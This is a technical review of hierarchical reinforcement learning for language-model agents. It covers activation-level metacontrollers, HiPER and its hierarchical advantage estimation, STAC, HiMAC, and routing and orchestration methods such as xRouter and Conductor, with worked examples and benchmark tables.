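Each layer of the base model adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. To test whether this vector contains the current subgoal, the team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the vector at one layer and one time step and output a probability for each subgoal. In the gridworld, where guessing among four subgoals would give about 25% accuracy, the probes' accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. Perfect accuracy is impossible because an agent's first few moves often fit several subgoals.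 The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent continued.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the next experiment changed the activations. A controller is a matrix $U_t$ that modifies the residual stream $e_{t,l}$ after layer $l$ at time $t$:

$$e_{t,l} \leftarrow e_{t,l} + U_t\, e_{t,l}.$$

Suppose the activation has only two numbers, 1 and 2, and the controller adds half of the second number to the first. The activation becomes 2 and 2. If the second number were −2, the first would become 0. The change therefore depends on the situation, and the later layers still receive information about the agent's surroundings. One fixed matrix can make the agent go left in one place and up in another, as an option's policy would.

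Kobayashi and colleagues trained one matrix per subgoal on labelled recordings, with the base model frozen. They then switched on the matrices in the order each test task required. The agents had a high success rate, although the base model had never seen these transitions or sequences this long. Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still decode the subgoal close to the output. A likely reason is that the model needs several layers to turn a subgoal into an action, so a change near the output has too little effect.

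### Learning the controllers without labels

The metacontroller is a second network that learns to produce the controllers without labels. During training, it first reads the base model's activations for an entire recording and summarises them in 32 numbers. It then repeats four operations at every time step:

1. An encoder combines the summary with the current activation and a memory of earlier ones. It outputs the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$ of a Gaussian distribution, from which the metacontroller samples a proposed code $\tilde z_t$ of eight numbers.
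2. A switching unit outputs a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, based on the current activation, the memory and the previous code.
3. The metacontroller mixes the proposal with the previous code: $z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1 - \beta_t) z_{t-1}$.
4. A decoder turns $z_t$ into the matrix $U_t$, and the base model predicts the next action from the modified activation.

If one number in the previous code is 2 and its proposed new value is −1, then $\beta_t = 0$ keeps the 2, $\beta_t = 1$ replaces it with −1, and $\beta_t = 0.1$ gives 1.7. The switching unit acts as a learned stopping rule. The code and the base model together act as an option's policy, and there is no initiation set.

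The encoder takes future steps as input because the first steps alone may not show whether an agent is heading for red or green. The switching unit uses only past steps, so it can still work while the agent is acting, when there is no recording of what comes next.

Training adjusts the metacontroller's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$L(\phi) = \sum_t \left[ -\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) \right].$$

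The first term penalises poor predictions of the expert's actions $a_t$ from the observations $o_{1:t}$ and the codes. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. This limits how much information about the future the encoder can put into the codes. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the second term before weighting is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. This is 0 for an uninformative proposal with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and about 2.3 for a specific one with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$.

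When $\beta_t$ is 0, the metacontroller does not use the proposal, so the encoder can leave it uninformative. Sending a specific code once and keeping it for ten steps therefore incurs a penalty of 2.3, compared with 23 for sending a new one at each step. This resembles a deliberation cost, even though no term in the objective penalises switching itself.

After training, $\beta_t$ was close to 0 most of the time and rose to about 1 when the expert moved on to its next subgoal. In the ant environment, the switches divided the recordings into subgoals almost perfectly. A contributor to *metacontroller-pytorch*, an open-source version of the system on PyPI, has since reproduced interpretable segmentation in BabyAI, another gridworld.

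The codes also carried over to new situations, but less reliably. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that were active when the ant reached a particular colour, then inserted them in other episodes. Inserting a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%, even though the expert recordings rarely show an agent turning back from one colour to seek another. For a transition absent from the training tasks, inserting the right code raised success from 10% to 24%. These codes were sampled at random, without any training on reward, so some were probably poor examples.

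### Why the base model has to stay frozen

When the same objective trained the base model and the metacontroller together, the useful switching pattern disappeared. For most values of $\alpha$, the system switched once at the beginning and kept that code for the whole recording, so it had collapsed to a single option.

In the gridworld, the reason may be that encoding a whole task takes fewer bits than encoding its subgoals separately. By a rough count, identifying one of the 16 training tasks takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, while sending three colour pairs separately, each chosen from four, takes $3 \times 2 = 6$. A base model that can still change may therefore learn to unpack the whole task from a single code, leaving no separate subgoal codes to recombine later. A frozen base model cannot adapt in this way.

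The researchers examined the effect by varying $\alpha$ and plotting the prediction error against the information in the codes. With a frozen base model, the curve had a gap just before the solutions that switched at subgoals, where a little more information greatly reduced the error. Such a gap makes the result less sensitive to $\alpha$. For example, suppose that using no code gives an error of 10, sending each subgoal once gives an error of 4 and uses 6 units of information, and sending a code at every step gives an error of 3 and uses 40 units. Sending each subgoal once then minimises the error plus $\alpha$ times the information for any $\alpha$ between about 0.03 and 1.

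Joint training started from random parameters in the gridworld but from the pretrained base model in the ant environment. The ant result therefore indicates that pretraining isn't enough if later training can overwrite what the model learned. The curves for each environment came from one randomly chosen base model, with ten training runs at each value of $\alpha$.

### Reinforcement learning over codes

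In internal reinforcement learning, the agent's actions are codes, and the base model becomes part of the environment. A new policy replaces the encoder because the encoder requires information from the future. The policy observes the residual stream and samples a code, which the decoder turns into a controller. The base model chooses primitive actions under that controller until $\beta_t$ passes a threshold, and then the policy samples another code. This is call-and-return execution, and the policy's decision problem is a semi-MDP.

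If the switches match the subgoals, the policy makes six choices in the gridworld test instead of up to 100, and four in the ant test instead of up to 500. Random exploration also succeeds far more often. Suppose each random code took the agent to one of the four colour pairs with equal probability and never failed. Six random codes would then complete the gridworld task once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts, or about once every four batches.

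Training only the choice of codes also reduces noise in the gradient. Suppose the policy outputs a mean $\mu$ and adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with variance 1 to get $z$. The log-probability of $z$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(z - \mu)^2$ plus a constant, so the REINFORCE estimate for that choice is

$$R\, \varepsilon\, \nabla \mu.$$

An alternative is to treat every primitive action as a choice and send gradients back through the base model to the policy, which gives

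$$R \left[ \sum_t \nabla_z \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z) \right] \nabla \mu.$$

Here the sum covers all the steps taken under the code. If each step contributed independent noise with variance $v$, a code lasting 100 steps would contribute a total variance of $100v$, while the first estimate contains only one $\varepsilon$ however long the code lasts. But the second estimate makes better use of how the actions depend on the code, and the noise in the first grows with the number of dimensions in $z$. Internal reinforcement learning therefore has the greatest advantage when codes have few dimensions and last for many steps.

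The researchers compared it with four other methods, with 30 runs per method in each environment. One was CompILE, a 2019 method that also divides unlabelled demonstrations into segments and learns a code for each.

| Method | Base model | When it chooses | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | Pretrained and frozen | At learned switches | High success rate |
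| Forced switching | Pretrained and frozen | At every step | Some early success, but failed to learn |
| Joint training | Trained with the metacontroller | At learned switches | Stayed near zero |
| CompILE | Pretrained, then trained further | At learned switches | Stayed near zero |
| Standard fine-tuning | Pretrained, then fine-tuned on reward | At every step | Failed to learn |

None of the four alternatives learned its task within a million episodes. Forced switching is the most informative comparison because it succeeded relatively often at the start, so it had successes to learn from. Its failure suggests that better exploration, which explained most of the benefit of hierarchy in the 2019 ant experiments, was not enough here. Choosing a new code at every step also made credit assignment harder.

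The comparison with CompILE is less direct. Kobayashi and colleagues adapted it to their architecture, and its module for generating codes received the raw observations instead of the base model's activations. CompILE also needs an expected switching rate and a maximum number of segments in advance. The ant's scores are relative to an expert that completed the test task 70% of the time, so a score of 100% would mean matching that expert. Each environment had only one test task.

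### What the method needs

The recordings have to contain subgoals that recur in different combinations, or there will be nothing reusable to find. They also have to contain little random action when the metacontroller learns from them. The base model formed useful representations even when the experts sometimes acted at random, but the metacontroller compressed subgoals into codes better as the demonstrations got closer to optimal, so the team trained it on demonstrations with less randomness. Such data may be hard to collect for open-ended work.

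The switching unit must also detect the end of a subgoal from past information alone. This is easy when the subgoal ends on a coloured cell. For less obvious endings, the researchers suggest giving the switching unit future information during training, then teaching a second unit to imitate it using only past information.

Reward changes only which codes the agent chooses, since the base model, decoder and switching unit stay fixed. The agent can combine known behaviours in new orders, but it can't learn a movement that the base model can't produce, or correct a switching unit that stops too early. Hand-written options impose a similar limit.

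### Evidence from language models

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest language-model reasoning as a direction for future work, but caution that their results come from controlled tasks. Their base models had activations of only 256 numbers and were trained on data built from a few subgoals. They did not test whether a metacontroller would find useful options in a large language model.

Such a model would first need to represent something that lasts for many tokens. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that models completing rhyming couplets often identify a rhyme ahead of time. Planning ability increased with model size, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

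Models trained to reason provide more encouraging evidence. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared four such models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with their base versions. They recorded the activation at the end of each sentence and fitted a statistical model with a few hidden states, each with its own rule for how the activations change. In all four pairs, transitions between states were further from random in the reasoning model. The change in persistence varied more across pairs. In the Llama pair, the probability of staying in the same state for the next sentence rose from 70% to 82%, which lengthened the average run from 3.3 to 5.6 sentences. In one Qwen pair, the probability fell slightly, from 78% to 77%.

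Shuffling the sentences removed the fitted model's advantage in predicting activations, so the states depend on the order of the reasoning. Transplanting the dynamics of a reasoning model into its base model also improved performance on hard problems. The states align with stages of reasoning, but this does not show that a policy could learn to select them for reward.

Other researchers add hidden choices to a language model instead of looking for existing ones. Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2026), in *OLLM*, gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model ten "options" for each next token. The model could answer about 70% of a set of mathematics problems correctly if the best option were always chosen, compared with 51% for ordinary fine-tuning. The 70% is an upper limit on what a policy for choosing options could achieve, and the paper leaves reinforcement learning over the options to future work.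 Each choice lasts only one token, so these are not options in the sense of Sutton and colleagues.

In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), a language model writes one marker to begin a stretch of hidden reasoning and another to end it. The hidden steps produce no tokens and have no probabilities for a policy gradient to adjust, so reinforcement learning directly trains only the choice of when to enter and leave. Internal reinforcement learning instead uses reward to adjust the probability distribution that its codes come from, and leaves the timing of the switches as the metacontroller learned it from recordings.

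## HiPER: language-model agents that set their own subgoals

Google's internal controllers choose among hidden codes, and reward does not change the rule for when to switch codes. A language model can instead write its subgoals in ordinary words, and learn from reward both what to write and when to replace it. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to do this and to choose every action.

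HiPER uses two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent types commands to do household tasks in at most 50 turns. In WebShop, it has at most 15 turns to find and buy a product that fits a description. The main reward, 10 for success, arrives only at the end, which makes credit assignment hard.

### Keep or switch, then act

At each turn, the prompt contains the task, the current observation, a few recent observations and actions, the current subgoal, and a list of allowed actions. The model then writes KEEP or SWITCH, a subgoal, and an action, in that order. It copies the old subgoal after KEEP and writes a new one after SWITCH.

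In one ALFWorld episode, the task was to put a clean knife on a side table. The agent kept the subgoal "find a knife" for three turns while it checked two tables and picked up a knife. It then spent two turns cleaning the knife and two taking it to the side table.

Let $q_t$ be 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and let $o_t$ be the subgoal. The probability of everything the model decides in state $s_t$ is

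$$\pi(q_t \mid s_t, o_{t-1}) \;\cdot\; \pi(o_t \mid s_t)^{q_t} \;\cdot\; \pi(a_t \mid s_t, o_t).$$

The exponent removes the middle factor when the agent keeps its subgoal, because copying involves no choice.

The three factors correspond, in order, to the stopping rule, the policy over options, and the policy of the running option. As in the option-critic, there is no initiation set. The main difference is that this model can write any short phrase as a subgoal, whereas the option-critic needs a fixed number of options. The option-critic also learns each option from scratch, while this model's pretraining has already taught it something about subgoals such as finding a knife. All subgoals share one set of parameters, so training on one can improve or worsen performance on the others.

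However, a newly worded subgoal doesn't guarantee new behaviour. In the paper's WebShop example, the first subgoal repeats most of the shopping request and the second only rearranges it. Peng and colleagues say planning is less pronounced in WebShop because its episodes are much shorter.

### Credit within and across segments

The logarithm of the product above is a sum, so the policy gradient has three parts, one for each kind of decision. Each part needs its own advantage, an estimate of how much better a decision turned out than the average decision in that situation.

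PPO usually gets its advantages from generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the surprises that follow an action:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{\ell \geq t} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell - t}\, \delta_\ell.$$

Each $\delta$ is any reward from one turn plus the change in the critic's forecast. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. A smaller $\lambda$ gives less weight to later $\delta$ terms, so the estimate depends more on the critic.

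HiPER's version, hierarchical advantage estimation (HAE), divides the episode into segments, each covering the turns spent on one subgoal. The critic outputs $V^{\text{high}}(s)$, the expected return when the agent is about to write a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$, the expected return while it follows subgoal $o$.

HAE computes advantages for actions with the GAE sum, using $V^{\text{low}}$ and stopping at the end of the segment. The last temporal-difference error in the segment compares the critic's prediction with $V^{\text{high}}$ of the state where the next subgoal begins. Credit from later segments reaches these actions only through this value.

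For subgoals, HAE treats a whole segment as one step. If a segment starts at turn $b$ and lasts $k$ turns, its surprise is

$$\delta^{\text{high}}_b = \left( r_b + \gamma r_{b+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{b+k-1} \right) + \gamma^k V^{\text{high}}(s_{b+k}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_b).$$

This temporal-difference error is the semi-MDP value target minus the old estimate. To compute a subgoal's advantage, HiPER adds the errors from later segments to this one, discounting them by $\gamma$ for every turn but by $\lambda$ only once per segment.

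Suppose an episode has six turns, three to find a knife and three to put it away, with a reward of 10 for success at the end. For simplicity, let $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and suppose the flat and hierarchical critics produce the same values. The table gives the advantage of each action if the episode succeeds and if it fails on the last turn.

| Turn | Subgoal | Critic's value | Flat, success | Flat, failure | HAE, success | HAE, failure |
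|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the knife | 4 | 6 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Find the knife | 3 | 7 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Find the knife | 5 | 5 | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Put it away | 6 | 4 | −6 | 4 | −6 |
| 5 | Put it away | 8 | 2 | −8 | 2 | −8 |
| 6 | Put it away | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 | −9 |

The flat estimate for the knife search is negative when the agent later fails to put the knife away. HAE credits the search with reaching a state of value 6, whatever happens next. That value means a 60% chance of success, so the flat estimate for turn 1 averages $0.6 \times 6 - 0.4 \times 4 = 2$. The two methods agree on average, but HAE removes the noise that comes from the second segment.

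This benefit doesn't extend to the choice of subgoal. The first segment's surprise is $6 - 4 = 2$, and the second's is $10 - 6 = 4$ after a success or $0 - 6 = -6$ after a failure. Adding the two gives the first subgoal an advantage of 6 or −4, which is as noisy as the flat estimate. Peng and colleagues' proof that HAE reduces variance applies only to the actions, and it assumes exact values and $\lambda = 1$.

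When $\lambda$ is below 1, subgoals have a different benefit, because late surprises count for more in the credit given to early decisions. HiPER uses $\lambda = 0.95$. Under flat GAE with this setting, a surprise on turn 50 reaches turn 1 with a weight of $0.95^{49} = 0.08$, before any discounting. If the episode consists of ten five-turn segments, the surprise reaches the first subgoal with a weight of $0.95^9 = 0.63$.

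For the decision to keep or switch, HAE first computes the gain $g$ from replacing the subgoal: the value of writing a new one now minus the value of continuing with the old one. If $\beta$ is the current probability of switching, the two possible decisions have the advantages

$$\hat A(\text{SWITCH}) = (1 - \beta)\, g, \qquad \hat A(\text{KEEP}) = -\beta\, g.$$

If a new subgoal has a value of 6, continuing has a value of 5, and the switching probability $\beta$ is 0.3, then the advantage is 0.7 for switching and −0.3 for keeping the current subgoal. The resulting update, averaged over the two choices, is the option-critic's termination gradient.

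### Results and ablations

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They compared HiPER with PPO, GRPO and GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. The GiGPO figures and some of the others come from the GiGPO paper.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
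|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3% | 5.5% | 14.1% | 19.5% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 56.8% | 85.4% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 67.4% | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 71.4% | 97.4% | 83.3% |

HiPER's lead was largest on some multi-stage tasks. When the agent had to find and place two objects, the smaller model succeeded 91.3% of the time with HiPER and 76.4% with GiGPO. In ALFWorld, the larger model passed 80% success after about 50 training steps with HiPER, compared with about 140 with PPO and GRPO. HiPER's four-point lead with the smaller model on WebShop is less certain, because its runs had a standard deviation of nine points.

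HiPER depends heavily on its critic, since an error in $V^{\text{high}}$ distorts the evaluation of every action in the segment before it. Replacing the smaller model's 1.5-billion-parameter critic with a 0.5-billion-parameter one lowered ALFWorld success from 95.3% to 87.5% overall and from 91.3% to 39.3% on two-object tasks. For the larger model, shrinking the critic from 7 billion to 1.5 billion parameters lowered overall success by only 1.3 points.

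HiPER also subtracts a small penalty from the reward each time the agent keeps its subgoal, to stop it from holding one subgoal for a whole episode. This is the opposite of a deliberation cost, which penalizes switching. The smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld was 76.6% with no penalty and above 90% at all five settings from 0.1 to 0.5, with a peak of 95.3% at 0.3.

The penalty may encourage finishing quickly as well as prevent collapse. At 0.3 per turn, keeping subgoals for 40 turns brings a total penalty of 12, which is more than the reward for success. The other methods did not have this incentive.

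### Subgoals that last one turn

An agent can write subgoals in the right format and still replace them almost every turn. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found this when they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with HiPER's public code. On 55% of ALFWorld turns, the agent replaced a subgoal it had written only one turn earlier. On another 15%, it kept a subgoal that had already lasted eight turns or more. They call switching too soon or too late "temporal abstraction instability".

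Nothing prevents it, because the switching advantage compares two expected returns without accounting for how long the subgoal has lasted. HiPER also standardises these advantages in each batch, dividing them by their standard deviation, so the updates stay large even when switching and keeping are almost equally good and the differences are mostly noise.

Their remedy, STAC, subtracts two fixed costs from the standardised advantage $\bar A$:

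$$\hat A^{\text{STAC}}_t = \bar A_t - 0.1\, c^{\text{short}}_t - 0.1\, c^{\text{stale}}_t.$$

The first cost, $c^{\text{short}}$, is 1 if the agent replaces a subgoal after a single turn. The second, $c^{\text{stale}}$, is 1 if it keeps a subgoal that has lasted at least eight turns. If a premature switch has a standardised advantage of 0.05, the cost lowers it to −0.05, so training makes the switch less likely. An advantage of 0.5 drops to 0.4, so the agent can still learn to switch early when that clearly helps.

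Unlike a deliberation cost, STAC also discourages holding a subgoal for too long, and its penalties are a tenth of a standard deviation whatever the size of the rewards. It changes only the advantage of the switching decision, not the reward or the critic's targets.

The threshold of eight turns comes from a rough calculation. Successful ALFWorld episodes averaged 5.6 stages, and 50 turns divided by 5.6 is about 9. The next table shows the effect of each cost on ALFWorld, averaged over three runs.

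| Agent | Success | Premature switches, share of turns | Stale subgoals, share of turns | Average turns per subgoal | Success with two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | 83.3% | 55.3% | 14.7% | 1.7 | 23.1% |
| Cost for premature switches only | 89.2% | 8.5% | 18.5% | 4.7 | 68.5% |
| Cost for stale subgoals only | 84.1% | 56.5% | 4.5% | 1.6 | 27.5% |
| STAC, both costs | 91.4% | 7.3% | 9.8% | 4.0 | 81.1% |

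Each penalty reduces the fault it targets, and the penalty for premature switches seems to account for most of the gain in success. Three runs are too few to tell apart the success rates of the partial versions. HiPER's success rate on two-object tasks is especially uncertain, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

On WebShop, STAC raised success from 61.4% to 69.3%. With Llama-3.2-1B, a model from a different family, STAC raised success from 28.6% to 52.1% on ALFWorld and from 1.8% to 17.6% on WebShop. Its ALFWorld gain was smaller, at 3.9 points, with the original study's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced premature switches further but lowered Qwen3-0.6B's ALFWorld success to 87.5%.

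These comparisons set HiPER's penalty for keeping a subgoal to zero, and Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned penalty might have achieved the same gains. The penalty encourages switching, so it may not make subgoals last longer. But it improved HiPER's results by 19 points in the original study, so STAC has not yet been shown to outperform HiPER with a tuned penalty.

### Writing the whole plan first

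The model in *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead writes the full list of subgoals before it acts, then works through the list, writing a marker whenever it finishes a subgoal. It can't revise the list along the way. If a subgoal takes too many steps, the episode ends with a penalty.

Training alternates between the two levels. The model first samples several plans for a task, carries out each one, and learns which plans did best. It then carries out the best plan several times and learns which actions did best. Because both levels use the same parameters, alternating only partly addresses the problem seen with HIRO's ant, where the upper level learned from a lower level that kept changing. Training both levels at the same time reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld success from 92.1% to 85.3%.

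Another ablation gave every subgoal a fixed number of steps instead of having the agent learn how long each should last. Success fell to 88.2% on ALFWorld and from 84.1% to 79.8% on WebShop.

HiMAC's published results are lower than HiPER's on ALFWorld at both model sizes. On WebShop, the two are almost equal with the larger model, but with the smaller model HiMAC reached 83.4% and HiPER 71.4%. Most WebShop tasks follow a predictable sequence of searching, choosing a product, setting its options and buying it, which may suit a plan made in advance. The papers used different code and training procedures, so other explanations are possible.

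### Flat agents that already plan

A capable language model can plan in its reasoning without any special structure, so outperforming a weak flat agent is little evidence that hierarchy helps. A fair test would give the hierarchical and flat agents the same base model, training data and computation, and would let the flat agent reason in text.

HiPER's flat baselines reasoned in text before every action, but their later prompts included only recent observations and actions, not the reasoning. Any plan was therefore lost unless the model worked it out again. HiPER keeps its subgoal in the prompt, where it also serves as memory. To separate the effect of the prompt format from that of the training method, Peng and colleagues gave the flat methods HiPER's prompt. With the smaller model on ALFWorld, PPO rose from 68.2% to 81.3% and GiGPO from 86.7% to 91.1%, while GRPO fell from 71.1% to 69.8%.

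The comparison between HiPER and PPO with this prompt comes closest to a fair test. Both used a critic and the same model, output format, and number of parallel environments and training epochs, and HiPER needed only 0.8% more memory. HiPER scored 95.3% and PPO 81.3%, but only HiPER was penalized for keeping a subgoal. Without that penalty, HiPER scored 76.6%, below PPO. Running PPO with a similar incentive to finish quickly would show how much of the gain comes from HAE.

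GiGPO with HiPER's prompt scored 4.2 points lower than HiPER, but with three runs each, the difference could be due to chance. GiGPO also used less memory because it needs no critic.

In the STAC experiments, HiPER had no penalty and still beat GiGPO by 83.3% to 59.1% on ALFWorld, with the same small model and number of environments. This supports the hierarchical method, though HiPER again had the critic as an extra resource. In one HiPER run, however, only 1.6% of outputs had a valid format by the end of training, so the software could hardly ever read the agent's decisions to keep or switch subgoals. The success rate was still 81%, which suggests that the agent could do most tasks without a working hierarchy.

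In an independent comparison, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with HiPER and with GiGPO, a flat method. They used the settings from the GiGPO paper throughout, which may have suited GiGPO better. GiGPO scored 93.8% on ALFWorld and HiPER 88.3%, and GiGPO led by about 15 points on two other benchmarks. The team's own two-level agent, which replaces the history of each finished subgoal with a short record, did best on all three benchmarks. Their ablation without subgoals is hard to trust, because its scores on all six types of ALFWorld task are identical to those listed for PPO and for another flat method.

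Results for flat methods also vary between papers. For GiGPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 85.5% on ALFWorld and 67.6% on WebShop, while *TIGPO* (2026) reports 91.0% and 73.8%. The 73.8% on WebShop is higher than HiPER's 71.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER's published scores still exceed those of the flat methods in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best of which reached 95.3% on ALFWorld and 80.3% on WebShop.

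Two other comparisons are less well matched than they look. HiMAC's ablation without hierarchy scored 66.1% on WebShop, the same figure that Peng and colleagues take from the GiGPO paper for ordinary GRPO, so it may not be a new run. *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) found that a two-level agent clearly outperformed a single-level one with the same 8-billion-parameter base model, but the two-level agent's planner learned from labelled subgoals, which gave it additional training data.

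All these models are small, and most did poorly in ALFWorld before training. Stronger models may need less help. Jin and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at 82.5% on ALFWorld with prompting alone, but only 38.6% on WebShop. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, a 2026 study of a planning agent, found that a planning layer that never called a language model reached the same competence on its task as a small reasoning model called on every turn.

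*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that reasoning alone is not enough. It proves that an agent that always picks the step that looks best now can do arbitrarily badly on long tasks, and that looking even one step ahead improves its decisions. HiPER's subgoals make it easier for the agent to stay with a plan, but the model still produces that plan through ordinary text generation, without being required to simulate what its actions would lead to.

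## Conductor and DeOrch: learning to delegate among language models

HiPER's agent writes subgoals and then pursues them itself. An orchestrator instead hands parts of a task to other language models, called workers, which differ in price and in what they do well. In the simplest kind of delegation, the orchestrator chooses one worker for each query and returns its answer. A routing network makes a similar choice among its modules, but those modules learn along with the router, while the workers are already trained and the router can't change them.

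### Choosing one model per query

Routing can help only if the models succeed on different queries. Suppose model A answers 70% of queries correctly, model B answers 65%, and at least one of them is right on 80%. Both are then right on $70 + 65 - 80 = 55\%$, only A on 15%, and only B on 10%. The router's choice matters only for the 25% of queries where exactly one model is right. If it picks the right model on a fraction $p$ of these, its accuracy is

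$$55\% + 25\% \times p.$$

Always using A gives the right pick on 15 of every 25 such queries, so the router has to be right on more than 60% of them to improve on that. If it were right on 70% of them, overall accuracy would be 72.5%. Choosing at random would give 67.5%, which is worse than always using A.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. The table shows average scores from the benchmark, as *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports them.

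| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| RouterDC | 61.3 |
| Always the best single model | 68.0 |
| GraphRouter | 70.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9 |
| Avengers | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
| A correct model for each question, if there is one | 91.6 |

The best router scored 3.9 points higher than the best single model, but almost 20 points lower than always choosing the best model for each question. It did nearly as well as sending each question to the model that was best on that question's dataset. The routers may therefore have learned to recognise types of question, but not to predict which individual questions a model would get wrong. Several recent methods, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

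The score of 91.6 isn't a realistic target, because with many models some will be right by luck. If ten models guess at random among four answers, at least one is right 94% of the time.

A nearest-neighbour router needs almost no training. As *LLMRouter* (2026) describes it, the router finds the stored queries most similar to the new one and picks the model that most often did best on them. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared this method with trained routers on five benchmarks. The trained routers were at most 0.006 better at ranking the models for a given query, and they had no clear advantage on hard queries, where predicting each model's success matters most.

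### xRouter: paying for each call

Routing can also save money by sending easy queries to cheap models. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to either answer a query itself or call one or more of a dozen other models. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{binary}} \times (K - \lambda C),$$

where $R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the total cost of the calls, $K$ is a fixed bonus and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. A wrong answer earns nothing, however cheap it was. For example, suppose $K = 10$, a cheap model is right 60% of the time at a cost of 1, and a strong model is right 80% of the time at a cost of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, their expected rewards are 5.4 and 5.6, so the strong model is the better choice. With $\lambda = 2$, they are 4.8 and 3.2, and the cheap model wins.

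In the experiments, raising $\lambda$ did not always lower spending. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the router with $\lambda = 2$ scored 71.7%. GPT-5 alone scored 85.9% at more than seven times the cost. But GPT-5-mini alone scored 76.8% at almost exactly the router's cost, so always calling GPT-5-mini would have been better. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the router scored 67.7%, much better than the best single model's 44.8%. That comparison is doubtful because GPT-5 scored only 17.6%, well below a small open model, and something other than ability probably held it back.

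Qian and colleagues had hoped that the router would learn to coordinate several models, for instance by switching models after seeing a partial result or having one model improve another's answer. Instead it learned to read the query, pick a model and format the response. They attribute this to too little exploration, since once picking one model works reasonably well, the router rarely tries the long sequences of calls that might work better. They propose training on examples of good multi-step coordination before starting reinforcement learning.

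The setup may also have prevented such behaviour. To control costs, the researchers disabled simultaneous calls and chains of calls and limited each interaction to three turns. Every extra call also reduced the reward. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't produce multi-step coordination. The choice of router also mattered. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family failed to learn routing, and the newer Qwen3-4B usually reasoned by itself and rarely called other models.

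### Conductor: writing the whole workflow

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, obtained multi-step coordination by prompting an orchestrator for it directly. The orchestrator, Conductor, is also a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its prompt explains how to write a workflow of up to five steps and includes examples. For each question, Conductor reasons in text and then writes three lists of equal length: the subtasks, the number of the worker assigned to each subtask, and an access list of the earlier answers each worker can see.

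One task was to write a program that counts certain stretches of an array. Conductor assigned worker 2 to develop an efficient algorithm, without access to other answers. It then assigned worker 0 to write the algorithm in Python, with access to everything before it. The system returns the last worker's answer.

The reward is 0 if software can't read the lists, 0.5 if it can but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. Training uses GRPO. Suppose 16 of 64 attempts at the same question are right and the rest are readable but wrong. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The same advantage applies to everything in the attempt, including the subtasks, the workers and the access lists.

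Training used two processors and took 200 updates on 960 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The seven workers were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and four open configurations, none of which changed during training. Because the workers were already capable, a small orchestrator could find successful workflows early and so avoided the exploration problem that small models often face.

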